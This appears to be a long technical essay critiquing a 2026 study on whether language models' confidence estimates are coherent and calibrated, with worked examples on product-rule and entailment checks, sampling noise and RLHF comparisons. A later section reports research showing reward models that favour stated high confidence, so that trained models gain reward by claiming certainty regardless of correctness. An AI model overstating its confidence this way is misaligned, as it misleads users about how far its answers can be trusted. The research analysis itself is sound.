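Such sums can be defended as coherent. Wang and Stengel-Eskin imagine a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan and gives 60% to his having been born in 1980 and, in another conversation, 60% to 1990. They suggest that this may not be strictly irrational, because the mere fact that somebody has made a claim can count as evidence for it, and the two conversations contain different claims. The same argument applies to the verbal confidences in the 2026 study, where the model gives each one after reasoning its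 way to a different answer. Strictly, these confidences are conditional on different information, so they needn't sum to 1.

That defence doesn't make the confidences accurate, though. A forecaster whose reasoning leads to a different answer nearly every time should learn to trust that reasoning less. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that Qwen3-8B's summed confidence tended to be higher on questions it got wrong. When they divided each confidence by the sum to make the confidences coherent, they also made them more useful, lowering the model's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.240 to 0.171.

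They divide only when the sum exceeds 1, which is sensible because a sum below 1 can leave probability for a correct answer the model hasn't listed. The 2026 study still counts such sums as violations. This produces an odd result for LLaMA-3.2-3B, one of the small models in its appendix, which got no SimpleQA question right. Its verbal confidence has an RMSCE of 0.000 and a normalisation deviation of 1.000, which is possible only if the model gave every one of its answers a probability of zero. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated. They are also coherent, since the remaining probability can belong to answers the model never produced.

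### Passing because the numbers are extreme

Saturated confidence can score very well on the other coherence checks. Verbal confidence missed the product rule by only 0.060 on average, had an entailment violation rate of 4.9%, and changed by 0.025 under reworded prompts. Matta and colleagues attribute these low scores to saturation and rightly dismiss them. If a model reports 1.0 for a two-step question and for each of its steps, the reports satisfy the product rule, because 1.0 ≈ 1.0 × 1.0, however the model relates the questions.

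An estimator that reports the same number $c$ for everything never changes its confidence when someone rewords a prompt, and never gives a harder question more confidence than an easier one, whatever $c$ is. The product rule is slightly stricter because it requires $c=c^2$, which holds only at 0 and 1. A constant 0.5 misses it by 0.25.

However, a saturated estimator can still fail. Logit-based confidence also clusters at the extremes, yet it missed the product rule by an average of 0.268, slightly more than agreement-based confidence did. It probably failed because it saturates at both 0 and 1. An estimator that gives 1 for the two-step question and 0 for one of the steps misses by 1. If every value were exactly 0 or 1, an average miss of 0.268 would mean that the rule failed on about 27% of the questions.

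Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found the same problem in a larger comparison of ten estimators on eleven models. They measured stability, meaning that confidence stays the same when the answer is reworded, and sensitivity, meaning that confidence changes more when the answer's meaning changes than when only its wording does. On SciQ, a set of science questions, verbal confidence hardly ever changed for any reason, with a stability of 1.00 and a sensitivity of 0.03.

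They also simulated an estimator that reflects how hard each question is but ignores the answer. It reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, so the usual measures of usefulness can miss the problem too. Among the seven measures in the 2026 study, normalisation comes closest to testing sensitivity to the answer, because if an estimator gives the same high number to every rival answer, those numbers will add up to far more than 1.

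The agreement-based estimator also passes two checks automatically, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge. Shares of a set of samples always sum to 1, and two wordings of an answer with the same label always get the same share, so the estimator would score perfectly on normalisation and reworded answers for any model. It could fail only the other three coherence checks: conjunction, entailment and reworded prompts.

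### The film director and the spouse

The conjunction and entailment checks both rely on how *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) built its questions. It merged pairs of simple questions in which the answer to one appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" It excluded pairs in which a trained model could answer the second question with the name removed, so that nobody could skip the first step.

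The 2026 study needs three numbers for each merged question:

- $f$, the confidence in the model's favourite answer to the full question;
- $p$, the confidence in the correct answer to the first step;
- $s$, the confidence in the model's favourite answer to the second step, with the correct first answer filled in.

The conjunction check measures the distance between $f$ and $p\,s$. The entailment check counts a violation when $f>s$, on the reasoning that anyone who can name the successor of Namibia's first president can also name the successor of Sam Nujoma, so the second question is easier. Agreement-based confidence was higher on the full question than on the second in 31.0% of cases, and the authors treat this as incoherence in the model itself.

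But a model with perfectly coherent beliefs can fail both checks if it is wrong about the first step. The following example isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's definitions. Suppose the question is who a film's director is married to. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to B being the director and 0.1 to A, who actually directed the film. It can correctly name B's spouse, but for A's spouse it spreads its probability evenly over ten people, at 0.1 each.

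| Director | A's spouse | Probability of each case | Answer to the full question |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | any one of the ten people | 0.09 | B's spouse |
| A | any one of the ten people | 0.01 | that person |

The probabilities of the twenty cases sum to 1, so they form a single probability distribution. On the full question, the model's top answer is B's spouse, with a confidence of 0.9. The researchers then fill in the correct first answer and ask for A's spouse, and the model's confidence is 0.1. Although no Dutch book exists against these probabilities, both checks record errors. The entailment check records a violation of 0.8, and the conjunction check compares 0.9 with 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and records a deviation of 0.89.

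The mistake is in the step from correct answers to beliefs. Matta and colleagues write that the entailment holds by construction of the dataset, but the dataset guarantees only that the full question and the filled-in second question have the same correct answer in the actual world. Monotonicity requires that in every world the model considers possible, its answer to the full question is right only if its answer to the second is right too. This requirement usually fails in the worlds where B directed the film, because there the model's answer to the full question is right and its guess about A's spouse is usually wrong.

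Filling in the correct first answer makes a question easier to get right, but it can still lower a coherent model's confidence. Similarly, a person who is talking confidently about the wrong director becomes less sure when they hear the right name.

The three numbers do put some limits on a coherent model. With probability $p$ the correct first answer holds, and then the model's favourite second answer has probability $s$. The full question's favourite answer must therefore have at least $p\,s$. It may also gain from all the other first answers, which have probability $1-p$ between them. So coherence requires

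$$p\,s\;\le\;f\;\le\;p\,s+(1-p).$$

In the film example, the range runs from 0.01 to 0.91, and 0.9 lies inside it. The upper limit exceeds $s$ by $(1-p)(1-s)$, so a coherent model can overshoot the entailment check by up to that amount. When $p=1$, the range shrinks to the single value $s$, and both of the study's checks become correct. A fairer violation rate would count only the questions on which $f$ falls outside the range. The study already has all three numbers for every question, so computing this rate would require no new samples. A complete test would sum over every possible first answer, as the law of total probability does.

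The conjunction check can go wrong even when the model has no false belief. One of the longer MuSiQue questions is what currency people use where Billy Giles died (Belfast). A model might give Belfast and London a probability of 0.5 each and be certain of the pound either way. Then $p$ is 0.5 while $s$ and $f$ are both 1, and the check gives a deviation of 0.5.

The paper describes the comparison behind the entailment figure in two ways. The main text pairs the full question with the second step, with the correct first answer filled in, but an appendix pairs it with the first step. If the researchers used the first step, the coherent model in the same case would count as a violator, because it is surer of the currency than of the city.

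The 31.0% is therefore the rate at which the model became less confident when it was given the correct intermediate answer. Some of those cases may well be incoherent, but others could come from the model being confidently wrong about the first step. Neither the published rate nor the mean conjunction deviation of 0.257 separates the two.

The study's better evidence of incoherence is that when two samples gave the same answer in different words, the logit-based confidence in them could differ by as much as the scale allows. The True/False prompt contains only the question and the proposed answer, so different chains of thought cannot explain the gap. The judge could still have merged two answers that differ in meaning. Matta and colleagues cite an audit in which Lamb and colleagues found this kind of sorting about 94% accurate.

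### What a violation refutes

According to Matta and colleagues, a failed structural check shows that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the estimator reports them unfaithfully, or both, but not which. They add that the difference hardly matters in practice, because either failure makes the numbers unfit for uses that require real probabilities. The film example adds another possibility, that the beliefs are coherent and faithfully reported but the check tests for something coherence does not require.

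The researchers also propose that if an estimator passes the faithfulness checks but fails the structural ones, the failure should be attributed to the model's beliefs. Agreement-based confidence doesn't pass the faithfulness checks, since it changed by 0.163 on average when the researchers reworded the prompt. By their own rule, then, its structural failures can't be attributed to the model's beliefs, although the researchers later call them "model-level failures".

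Part of that 0.163 must be sampling noise, and the authors attribute it to drawing separate samples for each wording. Suppose a model gives its most frequent answer half the time under both wordings. The answer's frequency in two batches of sixteen samples will still differ by 0.14 on average. If the model gives the answer 90% of the time, the average difference is about 0.08. Xia and colleagues avoid this problem by turning off random sampling and comparing only prompts that led to the same answer. But they left out agreement-based estimators, so their results don't give a cleaner figure for SliCK.

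Noise also affects the entailment rate, because the definition counts any excess as a violation, even one sample in sixteen. If a model gave its most likely answer half the time on both the full question and the second step, and spread its other samples across different answers, that answer would appear more often on the full question by chance in 43% of cases. If the true rates were 60% on the full question and 70% on the second step, which is the order coherence requires, the check would still report a violation about a fifth of the time.

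To address the worry about noise, Matta and colleagues compared results from 4, 8 and 16 samples on six models. As the number of samples increased, the calibration error fell from 0.436 to 0.339, while the spread under rewording rose from 0.438 to 0.508. Noise should shrink with more samples, so the rise in spread is decent evidence that rewording changes how those models answer. The experiment provides little evidence about entailment, a separate measure that is also subject to chance.

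Temperature also causes errors that more samples cannot remove. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each option's probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two candidates for director. It assigns equal probability to two possible spouses for the first candidate, and probability 1 to a single spouse for the second. Before the temperature adjustment, its probabilities for the full question, which asks for the director's spouse, are therefore 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the second candidate is the true director, these probabilities satisfy the product rule exactly, since 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

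Assuming for simplicity that the model picks each answer in a single step, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which favours the most likely answer. The second candidate's share drops from 0.4 to 0.31. On the full question, that candidate's spouse is the most likely answer, so the spouse's share rises from 0.4 to 0.47. The conjunction check now gives a deviation of 0.16, even though the model's probabilities were coherent at temperature 1.

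## The same study's comparisons for RLHF and chain-of-thought

The claim that RLHF and chain-of-thought make confidence more useful without restoring coherence rests on two small comparisons. For RLHF, Matta and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Nemotron, a Llama model that NVIDIA had trained further on human preferences. For chain-of-thought, they added "Let's think step by step" to the questions given to the smaller LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Both comparisons use agreement-based confidence and a subset of 200 questions per task, compared with 1,500 in the main experiment.

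| Measure | Ideal | Llama 70B → Nemotron | LLaMA-3-8B → same model, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSCE | 0 | 0.365 → 0.325 | 0.271 → 0.212 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.591 → 0.498 | no figure |
| Conjunction deviation | 0 | 15% worse | 0.244 → 0.144 |
| Entailment violations | 0% | no figure | no figure |
| Spread under reworded prompts | 0 | no figure | 0.498 → 0.488 |

The study's other two measures, normalisation and reworded answers, should be zero by construction for this estimator. The paper charts more measures for the two large models but doesn't give the values.

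These numbers fit the claim poorly. Calibration error fell in both comparisons, but discrimination fell to chance with Nemotron, and there is no AUROC for the step-by-step prompt. "More useful" therefore means only "better calibrated" here. The step-by-step prompt also cut conjunction deviation, a structural measure of coherence, by 41%. Sensitivity to rewording hardly changed, but the study classifies that under faithfulness rather than structure. The abstract states that common ways of reducing calibration error leave structural violations unchanged, yet conjunction deviation, the only structural measure with reported results, fell with the step-by-step prompt and rose with Nemotron.

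### Better calibration with worse discrimination

Confidence can become better calibrated while losing all ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 30 are right. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 20 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.5, and 10 of those are right. RMSCE is 0.41 and AUROC is 0.62. Now suppose that further training leads the model to give every answer 0.6, with the same 30 right. RMSCE falls to 0.30, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller on average, while AUROC falls to 0.5. The Brier score also improves, from 0.37 to 0.30. But a company that wants to act only on the best answers can no longer use confidence to pick out the group with 40% accuracy, as it could before the training.

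Nemotron's AUROC may be low because preference training can make a model repeat itself. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers from the preference-trained model fell into a single group. Agreement is then 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. Qwen3-14B's answers fell into a single group on 28.5% of questions after its chat training and on 1.0% before it. The rate depends heavily on how developers train the model, and it was as low as 0.5% for one model Liu tested.

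This explanation is hard to reconcile with Nemotron's lower calibration error, though. If all of Nemotron's confidences had been 1, an RMSCE of 0.325 would mean it got about two thirds of the SimpleQA questions right, while the study's main model got roughly 22%. Nemotron probably gave more varied confidences than that, or declined to answer more of the questions it would have got wrong, and the researchers drop refusals. Matta and colleagues conclude that alignment favours confident outputs, but a general rise in confidence should have worsened calibration on a test where most answers are wrong. They report neither model's accuracy nor its average confidence, which would help to explain the result.

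The step-by-step result is hard to interpret without the missing AUROC, for a similar reason. A model with 8 billion parameters presumably gets most SimpleQA questions wrong, so anything that makes its answers vary more will lower its confidence and improve its calibration, even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Raising the sampling temperature could do the same. Without the step-by-step prompt, the model's AUROC was 0.558, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

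### Nemotron's starting point

A before-and-after test of RLHF needs a starting model that hasn't had any. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), who introduced Nemotron in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for chat. NVIDIA's model card, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct-HF*, confirms this. Matta and colleagues call Nemotron an "RLHF-only variant" of Llama-3.1-70B, which is easy to misread as a raw Llama model plus RLHF.

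*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's chat training already included six rounds of preference training. In each round, Meta first trained the model to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), many of which a reward model had picked as the best of 10 to 30 candidates. Meta then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO doesn't use reinforcement learning, as classic RLHF does, but it trains on the same kind of human judgements.

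NVIDIA then added another training stage that used RLHF with a new reward model. Wang and colleagues had the language model write four responses to each prompt and trained it towards responses that scored higher than the other three. The comparison therefore measures the effect of more preference training with a different method and different data.

The last training stage may be a poor guide to the effect of post-training as a whole. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, much like the 2026 confidence study, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The chat version lost 38% of its original diversity by the end of SFT, another 23 percentage points in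 DPO, and 5 in the final reinforcement learning stage. Comparing only the last two copies would have shown 5 of those 66 points. Olmo's final stage rewarded verifiable answers rather than human preferences, so the parallel with Nemotron is loose. Still, agreement-based confidence depends directly on how varied the answers are, and it could easily have changed more during Meta's training than during NVIDIA's.

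Preference training also changed how Nemotron writes. Its responses on a standard chat test averaged 2,200 characters, against 1,729 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When Wang and colleagues asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the original model immediately answered two, while Nemotron spelled the word out letter by letter and answered three. If Nemotron often reasons step by step like this without being asked, the RLHF comparison is also partly a chain-of-thought comparison.

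There is also some doubt about which model Nemotron was compared with. The text names Llama-3.1-70B, but neither that model nor Nemotron is among the nine in the appendix. The appendix does list Llama-3.3-70B, with the same RMSCE (0.365) and AUROC (0.591) as the baseline in the text. Both figures are unlikely to match by coincidence, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

If the baseline was Llama 3.3, the comparison is weaker still. Meta released that model in December 2024, two months after NVIDIA published Nemotron, so NVIDIA can't have started from it. Meta's model card, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*, says this version was also trained with SFT and RLHF. It reports clear differences from Llama 3.1 of the same size, such as 77.0 against 68.0 on a set of mathematics problems. The study would have compared two separately trained descendants of the Llama 3 family, both with preference training,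 and any difference between them could be due to Meta's changes between versions 3.1 and 3.3 just as easily as to NVIDIA's RLHF.

### Thirty-five pairs of questions

The structural results rest on far fewer than 200 questions. The appendix gives LLaMA-3-8B, without the step-by-step prompt, an entailment violation rate of 0.400 with a standard error of 0.083. The standard error of a rate $r$ measured on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, so we can work backwards to the number of questions:

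$$n=\frac{r(1-r)}{\text{s.e.}^2}=\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{0.083^2}\approx 35.$$

The rate is consistent with this, since 14 violations in 35 pairs is exactly 0.400. The same calculation gives 11 violations in 39 pairs for Llama-3.3-70B, and between 14 and 40 pairs for the other models in the appendix. The paper doesn't explain the drop from 200. The researchers may have lost questions that had more than two steps or that a model declined to answer.

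The conjunction check needs the same two confidences as the entailment check plus one more, so it almost certainly used no more pairs than the entailment check. LLaMA-3-8B's deviations averaged 0.244, with a standard deviation of 0.214 across questions, so the standard error of the average is 0.214/√35, or about 0.036. There is no standard deviation for the step-by-step run. If its standard deviation and number of pairs were the same, and the two runs were independent, the improvement of 0.100 would have a standard error of 0.051. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about zero to 0.20, or from no improvement to a reduction of about 80%. Both runs presumably used the same questions, which would narrow the interval. I would guess that the improvement is real, but its size is much less certain than "41%" suggests.

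The 15% deterioration under RLHF could easily be noise. The 70-billion-parameter model in the appendix had a conjunction deviation of 0.286. If that model is the baseline, a 15% deterioration is about 0.043. With 39 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.235, the standard error of the difference is about 0.053, which is larger than the difference.

Even the fall in AUROC is less certain than the word "collapse" suggests. If the baseline model got 40 of the 200 SimpleQA questions right and 160 wrong, an AUROC near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.05. This counts each question once, because sixteen answers to the same question are not independent. The baseline's score of 0.591 would then be less than two standard errors above chance, so its confidence may have barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones to begin with.

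The finding that reasoning leaves sensitivity to rewording unchanged is also imprecise. According to the appendix, the test used 35 facts with 214 phrasings, about six per fact, and measured the spread in confidence across each fact's phrasings. If that spread varied from fact to fact by around 0.2, the comparison could miss a true change of nearly 0.1 in either direction. Part of the spread is sampling noise. With 16 samples per phrasing, a model that gave the same answer 90% of the time under all six phrasings would still show an average spread of about 0.18, and step-by-step reasoning couldn't remove that noise.

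The appendix also has weak evidence that reasoning might reduce sensitivity to rewording. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a spread of 0.323, while the six chat models with about 4 billion parameters or more had spreads between 0.498 and 0.677. Only the two smallest models had smaller spreads than the reasoning model. These models differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

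### Why writing out the steps can lower the deviation

There is a simple reason to expect chain-of-thought to improve the conjunction measure. Suppose again that the question is who a film's director is married to. A model that writes out its reasoning first names a director $z$ and then names that person's spouse $y$. Over many samples, the frequency of each final answer is

$$P(y)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(y\mid z),$$

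which is the law of total probability. If the model names each director as often as it does when someone asks only about the director, and names each spouse as often as it does when someone asks only about that director's spouse, its agreement-based confidence on the three questions will be coherent automatically. When a model answers in one go, nothing in the procedure forces its answers to fit together in this way.

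However, the deviation can also fall because of the sampling temperature, even when the model's beliefs were coherent from the start. In the earlier example, the model gives two candidates for director probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The second is correct, and only the first leaves the model uncertain between two possible spouses. When the model answered in a single step at a temperature of 0.5, the deviation was 0.16.

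If the model writes out the director first, the temperature acts on each step separately. The first candidate comes up 69% of the time, so each of that candidate's possible spouses gets 0.35, and the second candidate's spouse gets 0.31. The top answer's confidence is now 0.35, a deviation of only 0.04. This is three quarters smaller than the deviation when the model answers directly, although the model's underlying probabilities are the same. With or without the written step, the confidence on the full question stays within the range that coherence allows.

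Greater accuracy can have a similar effect. The study's check is valid only when the model is sure of the correct first answer, so if step-by-step reasoning helps the model find that answer more often, the check will produce fewer false alarms. Matta and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence on two-step questions, which may well be part of the explanation. To separate the two effects, they would need to report the three confidences behind each deviation, before and after the prompt.

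### Two readings of "without restoring coherence"

Read literally, the claim is that confidence was still incoherent after each intervention, and the study offers some support for this. With the step-by-step prompt, the conjunction deviation was still 0.144 and rewording still changed the model's confidence a great deal. The reasoning model in the main experiment also failed several checks. But a coherent model with mistaken beliefs could produce some of the remaining conjunction deviation, so the study doesn't fully establish even this modest reading.

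The experiments don't show that RLHF and chain-of-thought leave coherence unchanged, although the abstract's remark about unchanged structural violations could be read that way. The step-by-step prompt probably improved the only structural measure with a reported result. The RLHF comparison was too small, and its baseline too unclear, to detect anything but a large effect. Neither comparison includes figures for entailment, although the 31% violation rate on that measure is the study's headline result and the conjunction check already collects the confidences needed to calculate it.

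The paper is also inconsistent about RLHF. In the results, Matta and colleagues write that alignment comes "at the direct expense of accurate uncertainty quantification and structural coherence", but in the discussion they call it an open question whether RLHF degrades structural coherence. The discussion is right that this is still open. Their experiments also did not show that RLHF or chain-of-thought makes confidence coherent, or that either leaves coherence unchanged.

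A model family like Olmo 3 would allow a much better test, because researchers could run the same questions on the copies from before and after each training stage. Karouzos and colleagues also switched off written reasoning in the models trained to use it, so the same weights can be compared with and without a chain of thought. Accuracy fell, especially on harder problems, but the variety of the final answers barely changed. A study of coherence could use both methods and count how often confidence on a two-step question falls outside the coherent range, but it would need more questions. Detecting a change of 0.043 four times out of five would take about 470 pairs per model, assuming independent samples and deviations as variable as those of the 70-billion-parameter model.

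## What preference training does to calibration

Calibration error fell in the Nemotron comparison, which is unusual. Since 2022, researchers have mostly found that a model's token probabilities are better calibrated before preference training than after. The results for verbal confidence are more mixed, and hardly any of this work measured coherence.

### A temperature of 2.5

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied base models, which have learned only to predict text. They showed a model multiple-choice questions with lettered options and took the probability it assigned to each letter as its confidence in that option. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of tests in this format.

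As a quick extra experiment, they tried a version of the model trained with RLHF, and its calibration looked very poor. They then adjusted the temperature, which changes each option's probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of $T=2.5$ changes a probability of 0.95 on a two-option question to 0.76. This single setting largely fixed calibration on three tests, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's preferences between answers without otherwise distorting them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that no single temperature could correct.

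The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) includes a similar comparison for a much stronger model. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model had an ECE of 0.007. After post-training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF), the ECE was 0.074.

These tests could not have detected confidences that sum to more than 1 over the four options. The probabilities of the letters A to D come from a single distribution over the next token, so their sum cannot exceed 1 before or after training.

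*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeats the comparison on six open models. It also tests the trained models with and without the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. With the same plain prompt, post-training raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the chat template added another 0.027. The total increase varied widely by model, from 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B.

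Post-training usually includes both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and these comparisons don't separate their effects. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) does, by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

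The paper's explanation is that the first two kinds of training use a proper scoring rule, which penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If a model is systematically overconfident, lowering its confidence reduces this penalty, so training should remove the overconfidence wherever the correction is easy to learn. Under DPO, widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers can continue to reduce the loss after the probabilities have become too extreme.

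### Asking for the number instead

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to get better confidence estimates from models already trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On three question sets, the models' verbal confidence was typically better calibrated than their conditional probabilities, often cutting expected calibration error (ECE) by about half. The paper compared ways of estimating confidence in the same models, so it doesn't show that RLHF improved verbal confidence.

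Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In all six of their post-trained models, verbal percentages had a higher ECE than logit-based confidence. For Qwen3-30B with the chat template, ECE was 0.676 for verbal percentages and 0.194 for logit-based confidence.

Much of the disagreement could come from which answers the models had to rate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a confidence in every option, so three quarters of the rated answers were wrong. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.93. Over all four options, its ECE is 0.68. If it rates only the answers it would choose and gets 83% of them right, as Qwen3-30B did, its ECE is 0.10. A model can therefore look well calibrated on its own answers because it is usually right, even if it would be just as confident in any other answer.

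The chat format also introduces a new kind of inconsistency. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models the same question and answer twice, attributing the answer once to the model and once to the user. The models were more confident when the answer was attributed to them, by an average of 0.158 for logit-based confidence and 0.181 for verbal percentages. This is a failure of faithfulness, because only the attribution changed. Attributing the answer to the user improved calibration, but it did not remove the inconsistency.

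### Reward models that prefer confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced overconfidence to the reward model. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added a line to the responses stating a random confidence from 0 to 10, then checked which response the reward model ArmoRM scored higher.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
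|---|---|---|
| Better response against worse response, no confidence given | 2,737 | 231 |
| Better response with high confidence against the same response with low confidence | 2,884 | 89 |
| Worse response with high confidence against the same response with low confidence | 2,598 | 374 |
| Better response with low confidence against worse response with high confidence | 1,198 | 1,754 |

ArmoRM gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, which might be reasonable for the better responses, but it did so for the worse ones too. An unjustified high confidence number was usually enough to make a worse response outscore a better one. A model trained on such scores will get higher ones by always claiming to be sure. The bias was much weaker in Tulu-2-DPO, a second model that Leng and colleagues tested, which scored worse responses higher with high confidence in 1,755 cases and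 with low confidence in 1,222.

Some reward models may penalize hedging more than they reward expressions of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average scores from an OpenAssistant reward model: 4.029 for plain statements, 0.818 for statements with an expression of certainty, and −1.855 for hedged statements. The same paper found that language models still favoured confident wording over hedges at the highest temperature settings, so the temperature adjustment that helped calibrate token probabilities doesn't fix how models express confidence in words.

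Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. One of them, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on high-confidence and low-confidence copies of each response, so that it learns to score the high-confidence copy higher when the response is the better one and the low-confidence copy higher when it is the worse one. Before this training, their reward model scored the high-confidence copy higher for 2,785 of the worse responses and the low-confidence copy higher for 177. Afterward, the counts were 1,127 and 1,855.

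PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses the score. It removes the stated confidence $s$ (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), scores the remaining response as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\Delta r$ of recent scores. The reward is then

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\Delta r)(s-0.5).$$

Suppose the running average score is 1.0. A response that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.1 if it states 0.1. A response that scores 0.5 gets a reward of 0.1 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 0.9 if it states 0.1. High confidence therefore increases the reward only when the response scores above average.

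This reward is linear in $s$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 1 whenever its expected score is even slightly above the average, and 0 whenever it is below. Unlike a proper scoring rule, PPO-C therefore rewards extreme confidence, and only the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this.

Both remedies still reduced calibration error. Leng and colleagues trained two models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on six datasets with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 comparisons. PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of them, and PPO-C did in all 24. Discrimination improved much less often. AUROC was higher in 13 comparisons for PPO-M and 16 for PPO-C. When Llama3-8B answered the science questions in SciQ without step-by-step reasoning, PPO-C cut its ECE from 0.068 to 0.032, but its AUROC also fell from 0.651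 to 0.589.

Their results for ordinary PPO are also more mixed than their summary suggests. Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration relative to supervised fine-tuning, but in their results ECE fell in 13 of the 24 comparisons. The figures for Llama3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how this can happen:

| Training, with step-by-step answers | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
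|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.548 | 0.437 | 0.514 |
| Then ordinary PPO | 0.739 | 0.257 | 0.523 |
| Then PPO-M | 0.770 | 0.191 | 0.550 |
| Then PPO-C | 0.764 | 0.155 | 0.558 |

The error rates in the first two rows, 0.452 and 0.261, are very close to the ECEs, as they would be for a model that is always certain. The model was probably almost certain of nearly every answer before and after PPO, and its calibration improved because it got more answers right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* states that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. This claim is well supported for the probabilities of multiple-choice options, but too broad for verbal confidence.

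### Why the objective does not protect coherence

RLHF maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. For any one prompt $x$, the best possible result has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers $y$ sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

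$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the trained model $\pi$, and the second reaches its best value, zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. Training therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their rewards. When $\beta$ is 0.05, a reward advantage of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. If answers include a stated confidence, a reward model that gives slightly higher rewards to high numbers can have a large effect on the confidence the trained model states.

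This calculation applies to each prompt separately. The probabilities of the answers to "Will it rain?" sum to 1, as do those for "Will it rain heavily?", but the objective doesn't require the probability of rain to be at least as high as the probability of heavy rain. In practice, all prompts share the same weights, so training on one question can change the answers to another. This might help coherence or harm it.

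A common effect of the reward is sharpening, which makes likely answers even more likely. If the reward is higher for answers that the starting model already favoured, in exactly the right proportion, training squares each probability and rescales the results. For a yes/no question, this changes $p$ to

$$g(p)=\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

A forecast of 0.7 for rain becomes 0.845, and the 0.3 for a dry day becomes 0.155. If the original probabilities were calibrated, the new ones are overconfident. They still sum to 1, so a test that compares only a statement with its negation would not detect the overconfidence.

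Now suppose a coherent model gives light rain 0.5, heavy rain 0.3 and no rain 0.2, and exactly one of the three must happen.

| Event | Before sharpening | After, as separate yes/no questions | After, as one multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.658 |
| Heavy rain | 0.3 | 0.155 | 0.237 |
| No rain | 0.2 | 0.059 | 0.105 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.714 | 1.000 |

The answers to the separate questions now sum to 0.71, which leaves the model open to a Dutch book. The model's confidence in light rain also depends on whether the question is yes/no or multiple-choice. Sharpening can therefore make a coherent model incoherent even when applied identically to every prompt.

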